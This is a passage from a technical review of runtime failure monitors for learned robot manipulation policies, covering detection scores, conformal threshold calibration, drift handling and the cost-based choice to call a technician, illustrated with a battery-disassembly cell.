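The mug task may be harder for FLOAT because it uses the policy's own embeddings. Yu and colleagues found that many of the failures remaining after retraining came from the policy misjudging the mug's rotation or, in the marble task, how deeply the gripper held the cup. If the embedding does not record the rotation well, neither the policy nor the monitor can use it. A screwdriver bit sitting a millimetre to one side of a screw could cause the same problem.

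FLOAT's errors also follow from how it works. In one run, the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug, so the score rose and FLOAT raised an alarm, although the robot went on to hang the mug. In another, the policy failed early, but the alarm came only after a noticeable delay. A rusted but removable screw could cause a similar false alarm. On unit C, a delay of even a few steps could let the robot crack the lid.

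Computation time is less of a problem. FLOAT runs alongside the policy and took less time to compute than the policy did, even with more than 1,000 demonstrations and tasks lasting about 100 seconds.

After an alarm, the system also uses the score to decide how far to move the robot back. It looks for the last moment when the score was at most a fifth of its current value, and returns the arm to its position at that moment while a person restores the scene, for example by standing a fallen mug upright. For disassembly, this is useful only when the damage is reversible. Returning to the start of the lift would take the strain off a glued lid but would not repair a worn screw head.

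Over the three rounds, the share of work that needed human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points under ARMADA and by 8.8 points under Sirius, an earlier system in which a person watches the robot all the time. ARMADA needed more intervention at the start, partly because of rewinding. Its policies' success rates rose by 25.9 points on average, more than four times the gain under Sirius. These results come from the whole system, including rewinding and the retrained policies, so they do not show how much FLOAT's accuracy contributed. Without rewinding, the policies improved noticeably less.

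### Disagreement between successive action chunks

A monitor can also check the movements a policy has planned. Suppose a policy plans ten movements, carries out four and then plans ten more. The last six movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first six of the new one. If the two plans disagree about those moments, the policy may be switching back and forth between different courses of action.

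In 2024, Agia and his co-workers turned this idea into a score called STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, because many policies choose at random among several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. STAC therefore draws a large batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the two batches over the shared moments. It then adds up the distances since the start of the run:

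η_t = D(batch 0, batch 1) + D(batch 1, batch 2) + … up to time t.

STAC needs only some successful runs to set its threshold, with no failed runs or extra network. It worked well on the unfamiliar boxes, raising no alarm in 93% of the successful runs. Likewise, the label on unit A should not cause an alarm as long as the policy keeps making consistent plans.

STAC often misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, such as a robot stalling or drifting away from its target, it caught only 44% of them. It would probably also miss a policy that kept pulling steadily on a glued lid. Agia's Sentinel system therefore adds a vision-language model, a general AI model that can interpret images and text. The model uses video of the run and a description of the task to assess whether the robot is making progress. The combination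 caught 93% of the failures, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. In ten successful and ten failed runs of a physical robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm.

However, GPT-4o, which Agia used for most of the tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Newer models may be faster, but a monitor has only a fraction of a second to respond to a glued lid.

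STAC was also slow in later tests. When Xu and colleagues generated 256 plans per step, as in one of the original experiments, each check took 1.45 seconds, so they left STAC out of their physical tests. Its alarms also came late. In the square-nut task, the average alarm came at step 352, while successful runs finished at step 151. Much of this delay came from the threshold. STAC compares the running total with the final totals of successful runs, so a failing run usually takes a long time to exceed the threshold. With a threshold that changed over the course of the run, the average alarm came at step 119.

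### Classifiers on a policy's internal features

None of these scores is trained on failures, but *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that is. It is designed for vision-language-action models, which are large policies that follow written instructions across many tasks. Just before such a policy produces a movement, its last layer holds a list of numbers, e_t. When these lists were plotted for one policy, failing runs from different tasks tended to end up in the same region.

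SAFE trains a small network to recognise that region. One version passes each list through a network g, squeezes the result to between 0 and 1 with a function σ, and adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

Twenty healthy steps at 0.1 each give a score of 2, and five failing steps at 0.9 each then raise it to 6.5. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next, and its score can fall again if the run recovers. Each version takes less than a millisecond to compute because the policy has already done most of the computation.

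Training requires both successful and failed runs. For the physical tests, the team collected 30 of each on 13 tasks and held three tasks back to test the monitor on tasks it had not trained on. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% by chance. Averaged over the simulated tests, the two versions scored 81% and 82% on familiar tasks and 78% and 77% on new ones. logpZO scored 80% on familiar tasks and 71% on new ones.

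SAFE could learn that a new label is harmless if its training runs included successful units with new labels. It could also learn to recognise stuck lids and slipping bits, but someone would first have to produce those failures. On the battery job, 30 failed runs could leave 30 worn screws or cracked lids, though using scrapped units would be cheaper. After this training, it might still miss kinds of failure that were not in its training data.

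The training labels record only whether a run failed, not when. The first version of SAFE therefore learns to give high scores throughout a failed run, including the part before anything went wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a successor that scores each moment separately, and evaluates it by comparing the time of the alarm with the time the failure began. This measure is more useful to a technician than whether the alarm sounded during the run.

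### Requiring two signs of trouble

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only when images are unfamiliar and the policy is uncertain, since either alone is a poor sign of failure.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with a version of RND that uses only observation embeddings. To measure uncertainty, it samples a batch of action chunks and calculates how widely they scatter. It uses entropy instead of variance because if half the samples go left around an obstacle and half go right, the variance is high even though the policy has two clear options. To calculate entropy, FIPER sorts the samples into bins. The entropy is 0 if all the samples fall in one bin, about 0.7 if they split evenly between two, and about 2.1 if they spread evenly over eight. FIPER adds up the entropy across the steps of the chunk, then sums each of its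 two scores over a short window of recent moments so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

The tests of FIPER covered three simulated and two physical tasks. Training and calibration used 50 successful runs in simulation and only 10 on the physical robots. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, against 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. When it caught a failure, the alarm came on average 30% of the way through the maximum run time.

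An alarm on either sign caught every failure but also went off in 95% of successful runs, for a balanced accuracy of 53%. With the same type of threshold, requiring both signs caught 91% of failures and reduced false alarms to 35% of successful runs. That rate would still be a heavy burden on a line where most units are normal. A stricter type of threshold reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs, but it missed 28% of failures and gave later alarms.

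Requiring both signs helps avoid a false alarm on unit A, where the image is new but the policy's uncertainty may still be low. On unit C, it could suppress a needed alarm, because the policy's uncertainty may stay low as it continues the lift, however strange the images become.

No published study has tested these scores on units like A to D. The table gives what their construction suggests.

| Score | Data needed | Cost per check | A: new label | B: odd screw | C: glued lid | D: slip |
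|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or density (RND, logpZO) | Successful demonstrations or runs | About 0.04 s for logpZO | Likely false alarm | Alarm if the screw changes the embedding enough | Alarm once the gripper rises alone | Alarm if the slip is visible |
| Whole-run matching (FLOAT) | Demonstrations and successful runs | Less than the policy's own computation | Possible false alarm | Alarm after some delay | Alarm, probably too late | Alarm after some delay |
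| Chunk disagreement (STAC) | Successful runs | 1.45 s with 256 samples | Probably no alarm | Alarm if the policy dithers | Probably missed | Alarm if the policy dithers |
| Internal classifier (SAFE) | Successful and failed runs | Under 1 ms | No alarm if training covered it | Alarm if it resembles past failures | Alarm if it resembles past failures | Alarm if it resembles past failures |
| Two signs together (FIPER) | Successful runs | A batch of sampled chunks | Probably no alarm | Alarm if the policy is also uncertain | Missed if the policy is confident | Alarm if the policy is also uncertain |

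### Moving a monitor to a new cell

The same score can do well in one laboratory and badly in another. On the physical robot in FAIL-Detect, logpZO had the best result in 7 of 12 comparisons, but in ARMADA it raised alarms in most successful runs. Yu and colleagues attribute these false alarms to severe overfitting, meaning that the score fit its training runs too closely. They suggest that the method assumes new runs are statistically similar to earlier ones, and that random starting poses and a large workspace broke this assumption in their tests.

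That is plausible, but they report strictly aligning the starting pose and scene for the trials within each round, which counts somewhat against it. Other differences may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues trained logpZO on the policy's demonstrations. Yu and colleagues describe training it on successful runs, and their first 30-run calibration round could have supplied at most 30 of those. The image encoders also differed, so the two versions of logpZO worked from different embeddings.

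The number of calibration runs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues set the main thresholds using roughly 750 to 990 successful runs per task in simulation but only about 17 to 30 on the physical robot, where logpZO still did comparatively well.

Scoring one moment at a time probably made logpZO's results worse. When the FIPER team used it this way, it flagged most successful runs, and summing the score over a window of recent moments greatly reduced the false alarms. Even with a window, its balanced accuracy ranged from 55% on one task to 92% on another, although the same team ran all the tests.

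FAIL-Detect showed an early sign of the same problem, with false alarms on physical robots under unfamiliar starting conditions. Recalculating the thresholds from successful runs in those conditions generally improved results.

A factory that copies a monitor from one cell to another should therefore expect to start again with data from the new cell. A density score may rate the new cell's camera angles, lighting and fixtures as unfamiliar. Engineers would need to collect successful runs there, retrain the score if necessary, reset the threshold, and count false alarms on further successful runs. FLOAT also needs demonstrations of the same task on the same type of robot.

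### Run length and reported accuracy

All these accuracy figures may also overstate how well monitors detect failure. In most tests, a successful run stops when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until a time limit, so a monitor can score well just by raising an alarm whenever a run takes too long.

To measure this effect, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, replaced the monitor's score with a clock that used no sensor data. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five FIPER tasks. On one of them, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock reached 97% and FIPER 71%. On the recorded runs of the chair-pushing robot from the Sentinel tests, the clock reached 90%, while versions of STAC reached 75% to 85%.

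Li and colleagues confirmed the cause in a controlled experiment with 816 new simulated runs, changing only the rule for when a run ended. The clock scored 50%, which is chance, when every run lasted equally long, and 96.5% when successful runs stopped at completion.

FIPER did better on time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for late alarms. The clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on this measure, and it scored clearly lower on two tasks. But FIPER's early alarms were only modestly informative. Among runs still going a quarter of the way to the time limit, its balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough data.

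The audit did not include FLOAT, so the effect on ARMADA's figures is unknown. They may well be affected, because Yu and colleagues counted a run as failed if the robot exceeded a time limit, and FLOAT's score rises when a phase takes unusually long.

The clock result is partly good news for a factory, because a timer costs almost nothing and a screw still turning long after it should have come out is a sensible reason to call a technician. But a timer would not help with unit C, whose lid could crack long before the run looked slow.

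Li and colleagues also measured how much camera images added to a monitor that already used the robot's joint readings and actions. In 1,248 simulated runs of two pick-and-place tasks, adding images raised ROC-AUC by only about a third of a percentage point. Images may matter more when the problem is a screw or a lid the robot has not yet touched, but the result justifies testing a monitor without its camera before adopting a more elaborate vision model.

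### Monitors that track objects, force and touch

Two designs from late 2026 try to make camera-based scores less sensitive to irrelevant changes. *RAFAIL* (2026) scores the relationships between objects that matter for the task. A vision-language model labels the successful demonstrations in advance, and the monitor then runs without it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) represents the scene as a network of objects, predicts how it should change, and uses the prediction error as one of its scores. On the battery job, a new label would leave the relationship between lid and housing unchanged. A glued lid would break the expected pattern because it would still be on the housing after the lift, but this would show only after the gripper had pulled on it.

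Force and touch can reveal the problem sooner. FAIL-Detect used neither, and Xu and colleagues suggest that touch might allow faster detection. In *CoTacWAM*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a robot with fingertip touch sensors. A small recurrent network, separate from the policy, reads recent fingertip forces, twisting loads and joint positions. It raises an alarm only after sustained evidence of failure, because normal work also involves contact. The robot then tries a corrective movement, such as withdrawing a blocked plug, and starts again.

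With up to five retries, the success rate rose from 50% to 80% for inserting a plug and from 80% to 100% for wiping a whiteboard, with 20 trials in each condition. These figures measure the monitor and the corrective movements together, so they are not a detection rate. They show that a monitor based on touch can be useful on a physical robot.

Waiting for sustained evidence works for a blocked plug, which can usually withstand another moment of pushing, but it works less well for a glued lid. In the earlier example, the robot had only 0.3 seconds to stop the pull, so a monitor that waited half a second to be sure would be too late. A fixed force limit would still have to stop the pull, and the learned monitor could then help determine whether the lid was stuck or the gripper had caught on something.

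Touch data can also mislead. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) compared policies with and without touch sensors and found that the ones with touch sensors sometimes reacted to signals that did not reliably reflect the state of the task. On one task, they stopped too early and did worse than the camera-only versions. The comparison covered policies rather than monitors, but a monitor trained on a few smooth lifts could similarly treat every bump against the housing as a stuck lid. Its training data would need to include successful runs with ordinary bumps and snags.

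## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor that scores runs well can still raise too many false alarms or miss too many failures if its threshold is badly chosen. Several of the monitors described above set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. The method does not assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, but the limit holds only if new runs resemble the earlier ones. It does not guarantee a similar limit on missed failures.

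### A threshold from 30 successful runs

An alarm sounds if the score passes the threshold at any moment, so only each run's highest score matters. Suppose engineers record the highest score from each of n successful runs, and then the robot completes another successful run. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking.

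Let a be the false-alarm rate the factory will accept. The engineers sort their n scores from lowest to highest and use the one ranked

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A future successful run causes a false alarm only if it lands above that score. Of its n + 1 equally likely places, n + 1 − k are above it, so the chance is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than a. With 30 runs, the rule gives these thresholds:

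| Accepted rate | (n + 1)(1 − a) | Threshold | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.9 | The 28th score | 3/31, or 9.7% |
| 5% | 29.45 | The 30th score, the highest seen | 1/31, or 3.2% |
| 3% | 30.07 | None, because there is no 31st score | – |

The last row shows that a small calibration set cannot support a strict limit. The rank k must not exceed n, so n must be at least 1/a − 1, which is 9 runs for a limit of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With 18 runs and a limit of 5%, k would be 19, but there are only 18 scores. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021) point out in *The Importance of Being a Band* that the method then accepts every possible value. A monitor that followed it strictly would never raise an alarm.

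Robot studies sometimes calibrate with fewer runs than their stated limit requires. Xu and colleagues used a 5% limit throughout, but in five of their eight calibrations on physical robots, they used only 12 to 18 runs to set how far the threshold sat above the average score. They found that changing the accepted rate between 1% and 10% made less difference on the physical robots than in simulation, which they attribute to the small number of runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports test results for FIPER averaged over accepted rates from 1% to 10%, but the ten calibration runs on each physical task could support only the 10% limit.

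FIPER also trained its unfamiliarity score on the same runs that set the threshold. The paper states that its proof strictly requires separate runs, but reports that sharing them worked well. A network usually gives lower scores to runs it trained on, which can make the threshold too low for new runs.

Rounding also affects the false-alarm rate. An ordinary 95th percentile of 30 scores is the 29th smallest, and a threshold there has a false-alarm chance of 2/31, or 6.5%, rather than 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* uses an uncorrected percentile and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

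### Thresholds that change during the task

The simplest threshold is constant throughout a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a constant threshold for each method it compares, with an accepted rate of 10%. This suits a score that stays fairly level, but many scores vary with the step the robot is performing. On the battery job, the score might average 2 while the robot turns screws and 6 while it lifts the lid. Nearly all the highest scores in successful runs would come from the lift, so the threshold might end up at 9, and no alarm would sound if the bit slipped off a screw and the score jumped from 2 to 5.

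A time-varying threshold follows the normal course of the score. *Foresight* (2026) sets out a version for a robot failure monitor. At each moment t, the engineers calculate the average score μ_t of the successful runs and a measure of their spread, σ_t. They then find how far each run i rose above the average at its most unusual moment, measured in units of spread:

R_i = max over t of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t.

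Ranking the values of R_i gives a multiplier q, and the threshold at moment t is μ_t + qσ_t. If q is 3 and the spread σ_t is 0.5 during unscrewing and 1 during the lift, the threshold is 3.5 for unscrewing and 9 for the lift, so the slipping bit now triggers an alarm.

Because R_i measures the worst moment of each run, the false-alarm limit covers the whole run. Diquigiovanni and colleagues proved this for curves in general, with a method that uses some of the data to find the average curve and the rest to set the width of the band around it. The data are split because a run that helped to set the average lies a little closer to it than a new run would. Splitting the data leaves fewer runs for each step. In one towel-folding calibration, Xu and colleagues had 30 successful runs and used 7 for the average and 23 for the width.

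A simpler method ranks the scores separately at each moment, with no allowance for the number of moments. A run then has many chances to pass the threshold, so the limit no longer applies to the run as a whole. FIPER's tests compared the three types:

| Threshold | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Band around the average | 72% | 16% |
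| Separate ranking at each moment | 91% | 35% |

Conformal theory guarantees a limit on false alarms only for the constant threshold and the band. Even these gave more false alarms than the accepted rates of 1% to 10%, probably in part because many test runs involved altered objects or starting positions, where the limit does not apply.

A threshold that changes with elapsed time can also fail on returned products. If a rusted screw takes an extra 20 seconds, the threshold may rise to the level for the lift while the robot is still unscrewing, and a slip could then go unnoticed. Engineers could avoid this by tying the threshold to the stage of the task, such as the fourth screw or the lift.

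A time-varying threshold does not improve every score. When Xu and colleagues applied one to STAC, a score based on disagreement between action chunks, alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings. But a weighted average of the two detection rates fell in three of them, in one case from 0.72 to 0.46.

### What the limit covers

The false-alarm limit applies to the average over many possible calibrations. If engineers repeated the calibration many times, each time with 30 fresh runs, the false-alarm rates would average no more than 5%. A factory normally calibrates only once, so its own rate may be higher than 5%.

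*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the distribution of the share of successful runs that pass without an alarm. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n calibration scores, this share follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. When the threshold is the highest of 30 scores, the false alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all 30 calibration runs scored below the level that 5% of all successful runs exceed. The chance of that is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. About one factory in five would therefore get false alarms on more than 5% of successful runs despite following the procedure correctly, and about one in 25 would get them on more than 10%.

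Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a stricter standard, in which engineers choose how confident they want to be that their own calibration meets the limit. For 95% confidence in a 5% limit, they must take the highest score from at least 59 runs. With 30 runs, they can have the same confidence only in a limit of about 9.5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a standard tutorial, suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. A production line could collect that many successful runs during normal work if someone checks the finished units and conditions stay the same.

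The limit also applies only to the average false alarm rate across all units. Suppose 90% of devices come from a supplier whose units cause false alarms 2% of the time, and 10% come from a supplier whose dirtier units cause false alarms 32% of the time. The overall rate meets the 5% limit, although nearly a third of the second supplier's good units stop the robot. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each supplier, but each threshold needs its own calibration runs. Five suppliers would need at least 95 runs in total at a 5% limit.

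The calculation never uses a failed run, so it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that ignored its sensors and raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would meet a 5% false-alarm limit but miss 95% of failures. The FIPER paper states that its guarantee applies to recognizing successes, and that a similar result for failures would require failure data.

With failed runs, engineers could reverse the same ranking and set the threshold low enough that a new failure would probably exceed it. Limiting missed failures to 5% would require at least 19 failed runs. If 2% of units fail, the line would have to process about 950 units to get that many. The limit would hold only for the same mix of failures, so a threshold based on 19 runs with slipping bits might miss a glued lid. Engineers would also have to use only scores from before the damage.

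### False alarms per moment, per run and per shift

When failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 2% of 1,000 units on the battery line fail, and the monitor matches FLOAT's results for pouring marbles, with alarms in 97.78% of failed runs and none in 91.26% of successful ones. The monitor would catch nearly all 20 failures, but it would also raise false alarms on 8.74% of the 980 good units, or about 86. Fewer than one in five of the roughly 105 alarms would be true.

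The balance depends heavily on how often the robot fails:

| Units that would fail, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 79 | 55% |
| 20 | 20 | 86 | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 87 | 5% |

Improving the policy makes failures rarer, so each alarm is less likely to be true, even if the monitor performs exactly as before. Based on the mug-hanging figures, 1,000 units with 20 failures would produce about 16 true alarms and 172 false ones.

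The 8.74% false-alarm rate is counted per run. Yu and colleagues also report that FLOAT correctly stayed below its threshold at 99.33% of individual moments in the marble task, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.67% per moment. Each run contains many moments, so if false alarms were independent, a run with 100 checks would have a 49% chance of at least one. The actual rate per run was well below 49%, presumably because a score that passes the threshold tends to stay above it for a while. There is no fixed conversion between the two rates, so a factory needs the rate per run.

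The same problem arises when engineers set a separate threshold for each operation. If each of the battery job's ten operations had a 5% false-alarm rate and the alarms were independent, about 40% of good units would trigger at least one false alarm. Keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole run below 5% would require a limit of about 0.5% per operation, and therefore at least 199 calibration runs. The band method avoids this by taking the maximum over the whole run.

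Planning a technician's day requires knowing the number of false alarms per shift. If the line handles 250 units in eight hours, the marble figures imply about 21 false alarms, or one every 22 minutes. Even the 3.2% rate from the 30-run example gives about eight per shift. If the factory wants no more than one, the accepted rate is 1 in 250, or 0.4%, which requires at least 249 successful calibration runs.

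A stricter threshold also misses more failures. For half of all alarms to be true when 2% of units fail, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 2% with no loss in detection. The marble results give no evidence that raising the threshold alone would achieve this. The right balance depends on the cost of a call relative to that of a damaged unit, which should be weighed in the decision that follows the alarm.

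### When conditions change

Calibration runs reflect the condition of the cell when the engineers recorded them. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on the highest smoothed score of each normal run. It lists changes in the environment and in operator behavior, hardware wear and sensor drift among the things that undermine the guarantee in use.

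Suppose the highest score in 30 calibration runs was 8, so the threshold is set at 8, and eight of the runs peaked above 6. If a new lamp then adds 2 to every score, runs like those eight will cause false alarms, and the false alarm rate will rise from about 3% to about 27%. Screws from a new supplier can cause a similar jump if they are a different colour or need more torque. Tool wear raises scores more gradually, because a rounded bit wobbles a little more each week.

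Changes can also lower scores, which makes false alarms rarer but missed failures more common. This is harder to notice because no one receives extra calls, and only an inspection of finished units would reveal it.

Engineers can reduce the problem by spreading the calibration runs over several days and using both new and worn bits, and parts from every supplier. Thirty runs from one morning are less informative, because runs made close together share the same light, tool and batch. Even with varied runs, the threshold may be wrong for conditions they didn't include, as when FAIL-Detect raised false alarms under unfamiliar starting conditions.

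### Adjusting the threshold during production

Instead of recalibrating from scratch, the factory can correct the threshold after each unit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that adjusts the accepted error rate as results come in. A closely related version adjusts the threshold q directly. After each run that succeeds or would have succeeded, it applies

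q_new = q + η(e − a),

where e is 1 if there was a false alarm and 0 if there was not, and η sets the size of the correction. With a = 0.05 and η = 1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.95 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.05. The changes cancel out when there are 19 quiet successes for every false alarm, which is a rate of 5%.

This rule does not require new runs to resemble old ones. If all scores lie between 0 and B, and the threshold starts in that range, the false-alarm rate over T successful runs differs from a by at most (B + η)/(ηT). For scores from 0 to 10, η = 1 and T = 1,000, this bound is 1.1 percentage points. After the new lamp, a few false alarms would raise the threshold from 8 to about 10. With η = 0.1, the threshold would be steadier, but the same correction would take more than 20 false alarms and the bound would rise to about 10 percentage points.

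Large corrections make the threshold less accurate even when nothing in the cell has changed. A perfectly chosen 5% threshold gives 50 false alarms in 1,000 successful runs on average, but chance alone commonly moves the count by 7 either way. A rule that forces the count closer to 50 has to move a threshold that was already right to compensate for chance. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that a method can keep the long-run rate within a margin of its target that shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of runs, and still match ordinary conformal prediction in stable conditions, apart from a constant factor. Any margin that shrinks faster makes the threshold less accurate from run to run. The paper's method uses the ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the running count would otherwise leave its permitted range.

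A correct long-run false-alarm rate can also hide poor performance. A monitor could raise no alarms for 19 shifts and then stop the robot for every unit in the twentieth, and its average rate would still be 5%.

The greater practical difficulty is finding out whether an alarm was false. If the robot carries on, inspecting the finished unit shows whether the run succeeded, but if a technician takes over, no one sees whether the robot would have succeeded. The update rule therefore lacks the outcome of every run in which the alarm may have been false. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing online methods typically assume the true outcome becomes known every time.

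*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers the case where the system learns an outcome only by asking for it and giving up its own prediction on that occasion. The total shortfall against the best fixed threshold then typically grows like T^(2/3), where T is the number of units, so it is about four times as large after eight times as many units. In the battery cell, asking could mean letting the robot continue after some alarms while a technician watches. That is reasonable when the problem is a suspicious label, but not when a lid may be about to crack. The technician's opinion that nothing was wrong is a substitute that is easier to obtain, though it is sometimes mistaken.

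*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a robot that adjusted its estimate of uncertainty using only occasional human corrections. The estimate rose enough for the robot to ask for help when the expert switched to a different way of doing the task, but not when the expert worked consistently. Because the change was in the expert's behaviour, the result may not carry over to new lighting or a worn tool.

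ARMADA also adjusts the threshold online, but the published rule appears to move it in the wrong direction. Yu and colleagues set the threshold at the 1 − δ percentile of successful scores and state that δ decreases after a missed failure, which would raise the threshold and cause more misses. The printed direction is probably an error, and it did not affect the detection tests, which used a fixed threshold.

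Even with full feedback, the rule corrects only the false-alarm rate. Suppose failed runs used to peak at 9 or more, and the lamp adds 2 to the scores of successful runs but not failed ones. A threshold of 10 restores the old false-alarm rate but misses every failure that peaks between 9 and 10. The lamp has made the score worse at separating the two groups, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Adjusting the threshold can also hide a real fault. If scores rise because a worn bit slips more often, the threshold rises too, and the bit isn't replaced until it ruins a screw.

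A separate check for drift helps here. When conditions are stable, a new successful run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration runs. Five runs in a row would all rank in the top quarter by chance only about once in a thousand sequences of five, so such a streak is good reason to inspect the cell. Conformal test martingales combine the ranks into a running measure of evidence against stable conditions, which grows as unusual ranks accumulate. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) uses a fixed reference set, because adding new scores to it would gradually make data from after the change look normal. The method also allows for the error that comes from the set's limited size.

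*WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when changes are harmful or too large to adapt to. On the battery line, a slightly dimmer lamp might require only a new threshold. If scores rise steadily during unscrewing, someone should inspect the bit before changing any setting.

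## Choosing whether to continue, try another way or call

After an alarm, the run might still succeed, another attempt might work, or the unit might need a technician. The usual way to choose between continuing, trying another way and calling is to compare their expected costs. An option's expected cost is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes.

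### The price of a call

The standard rule for this choice comes from pattern recognition, where a program labels images or signals and may decline the uncertain ones. Chow described it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out the version that assigns a loss to abstaining, in which the program should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds that loss.

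For a robot, let p be the probability of failure if it carries on, L the cost of that failure and c the cost of a call. Carrying on costs pL on average, so the robot should call when

p > c/L.

Suppose a call costs 4 euros in the technician's time and lost production. If the likely failure is a scratched lid that costs 80 euros, the limit on the chance of failure is 4/80, or 5%. For a pierced battery that costs 4,000 euros, the limit is 0.1%.

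Technicians also make mistakes. If a technician would cause the same damage with probability r, a call costs c + rL, and the limit becomes c/L + r. With r at 0.5%, the limit for the lid rises only from 5% to 5.5%, but the limit for the battery rises sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Here r is the technician's error rate on the units the robot hands over, which are probably harder than average. If calls were free, the robot should call whenever the technician was less likely to fail than the robot. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a choice among several experts.

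A call is also of little use if the technician can't help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for when navigating robots should request help, using records of how helpful past interventions had been and how well the robot had progressed alone. The robot then asked mainly when help was likely to improve the outcome. A disassembly cell could keep similar records. If technicians rarely save units with a certain kind of seized screw, the robot could set those units aside without calling.

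### A separate limit for each step

A single risk limit for the whole battery job would be wrong at nearly every step. If the limit were 5%, the robot would accept a 4% risk of piercing the battery, an expected loss of 160 euros, to save a 4-euro call. If the limit were 0.1%, it would spend 4 euros on a call over a 1% risk of scratching the lid, an expected loss of 80 cents.

The loss L should include only what the factory loses by carrying on instead of calling now. On unit B, with its odd screw, the bit may not fit. If a low torque limit protects the screw head, the robot can then call a technician after losing perhaps 20 cents of cell time. Trying first costs 4.20p euros on average and calling at once costs 4 euros, so calling at once is cheaper only if p is above 95%.

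| Step | Failure | Loss from carrying on | Call when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the bit at low torque | The screw stays in, undamaged | A later call plus €0.20 | 95% |
| Lifting the lid | The lid is scratched | €80 | 5% |
| Taking out the battery | The battery is pierced | €4,000 | 0.1% |

When a step can go wrong in more than one way, the expected losses add up. Suppose a lift carries a 2% risk of scratching the lid and a 0.08% risk of piercing the battery. Each risk is below its own limit, but together they cost 1.60 + 3.20 = 4.80 euros on average, so the robot should call.

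The time-varying thresholds described earlier follow how the score normally changes over time and do not account for these consequences. A lift and a screw removal with equally unusual scores may need different responses.

### Checks before an irreversible step

An alarm during an irreversible step may come after the damage is done, so the robot needs to check the conditions for such a step before starting it. Checking before every step, however, would waste time.

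*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a control system for maintenance robots on the Moon. An AI model proposes a plan. The robot relies on the plan's assumptions for reversible actions, because a wrong assumption there only wastes time. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every precondition, using the least demanding set of measurements that suffices. An inventory record or the planner's assertion doesn't count as verification. Each measurement can confirm an effect, refute it or leave it undecided, and an undecided precondition blocks the irreversible action.

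In one mission, the robot had to take a module from a live power unit. Doing so would permanently damage the connector, so it needed approval from Earth. While it waited about five minutes for the reply, it removed the failed module from the other unit. Across 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the system never took an irreversible action on a false precondition, while a rule that always acted on assumptions did so in 7% of those trials. The system's median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under a rule that verified before every action.

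On the battery job, the robot could verify that all eight screws are out before lifting the lid, but no camera would show the glue on unit C, so the robot has to check with a small movement. *LEAF* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, includes an instruction to make a brief reversible test, such as lifting partway, before any action that is hard to undo. A pull that stops at 15 newtons would show that the lid is stuck without cracking the plastic.

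### Probabilities too small to measure

Chow's rule needs a probability, but a monitor produces a score, which engineers could convert to a probability by counting how often runs with similar scores fail. For a limit of 5%, 59 similar runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 such runs, and a new battery supplier or a new tool could make the count outdated.

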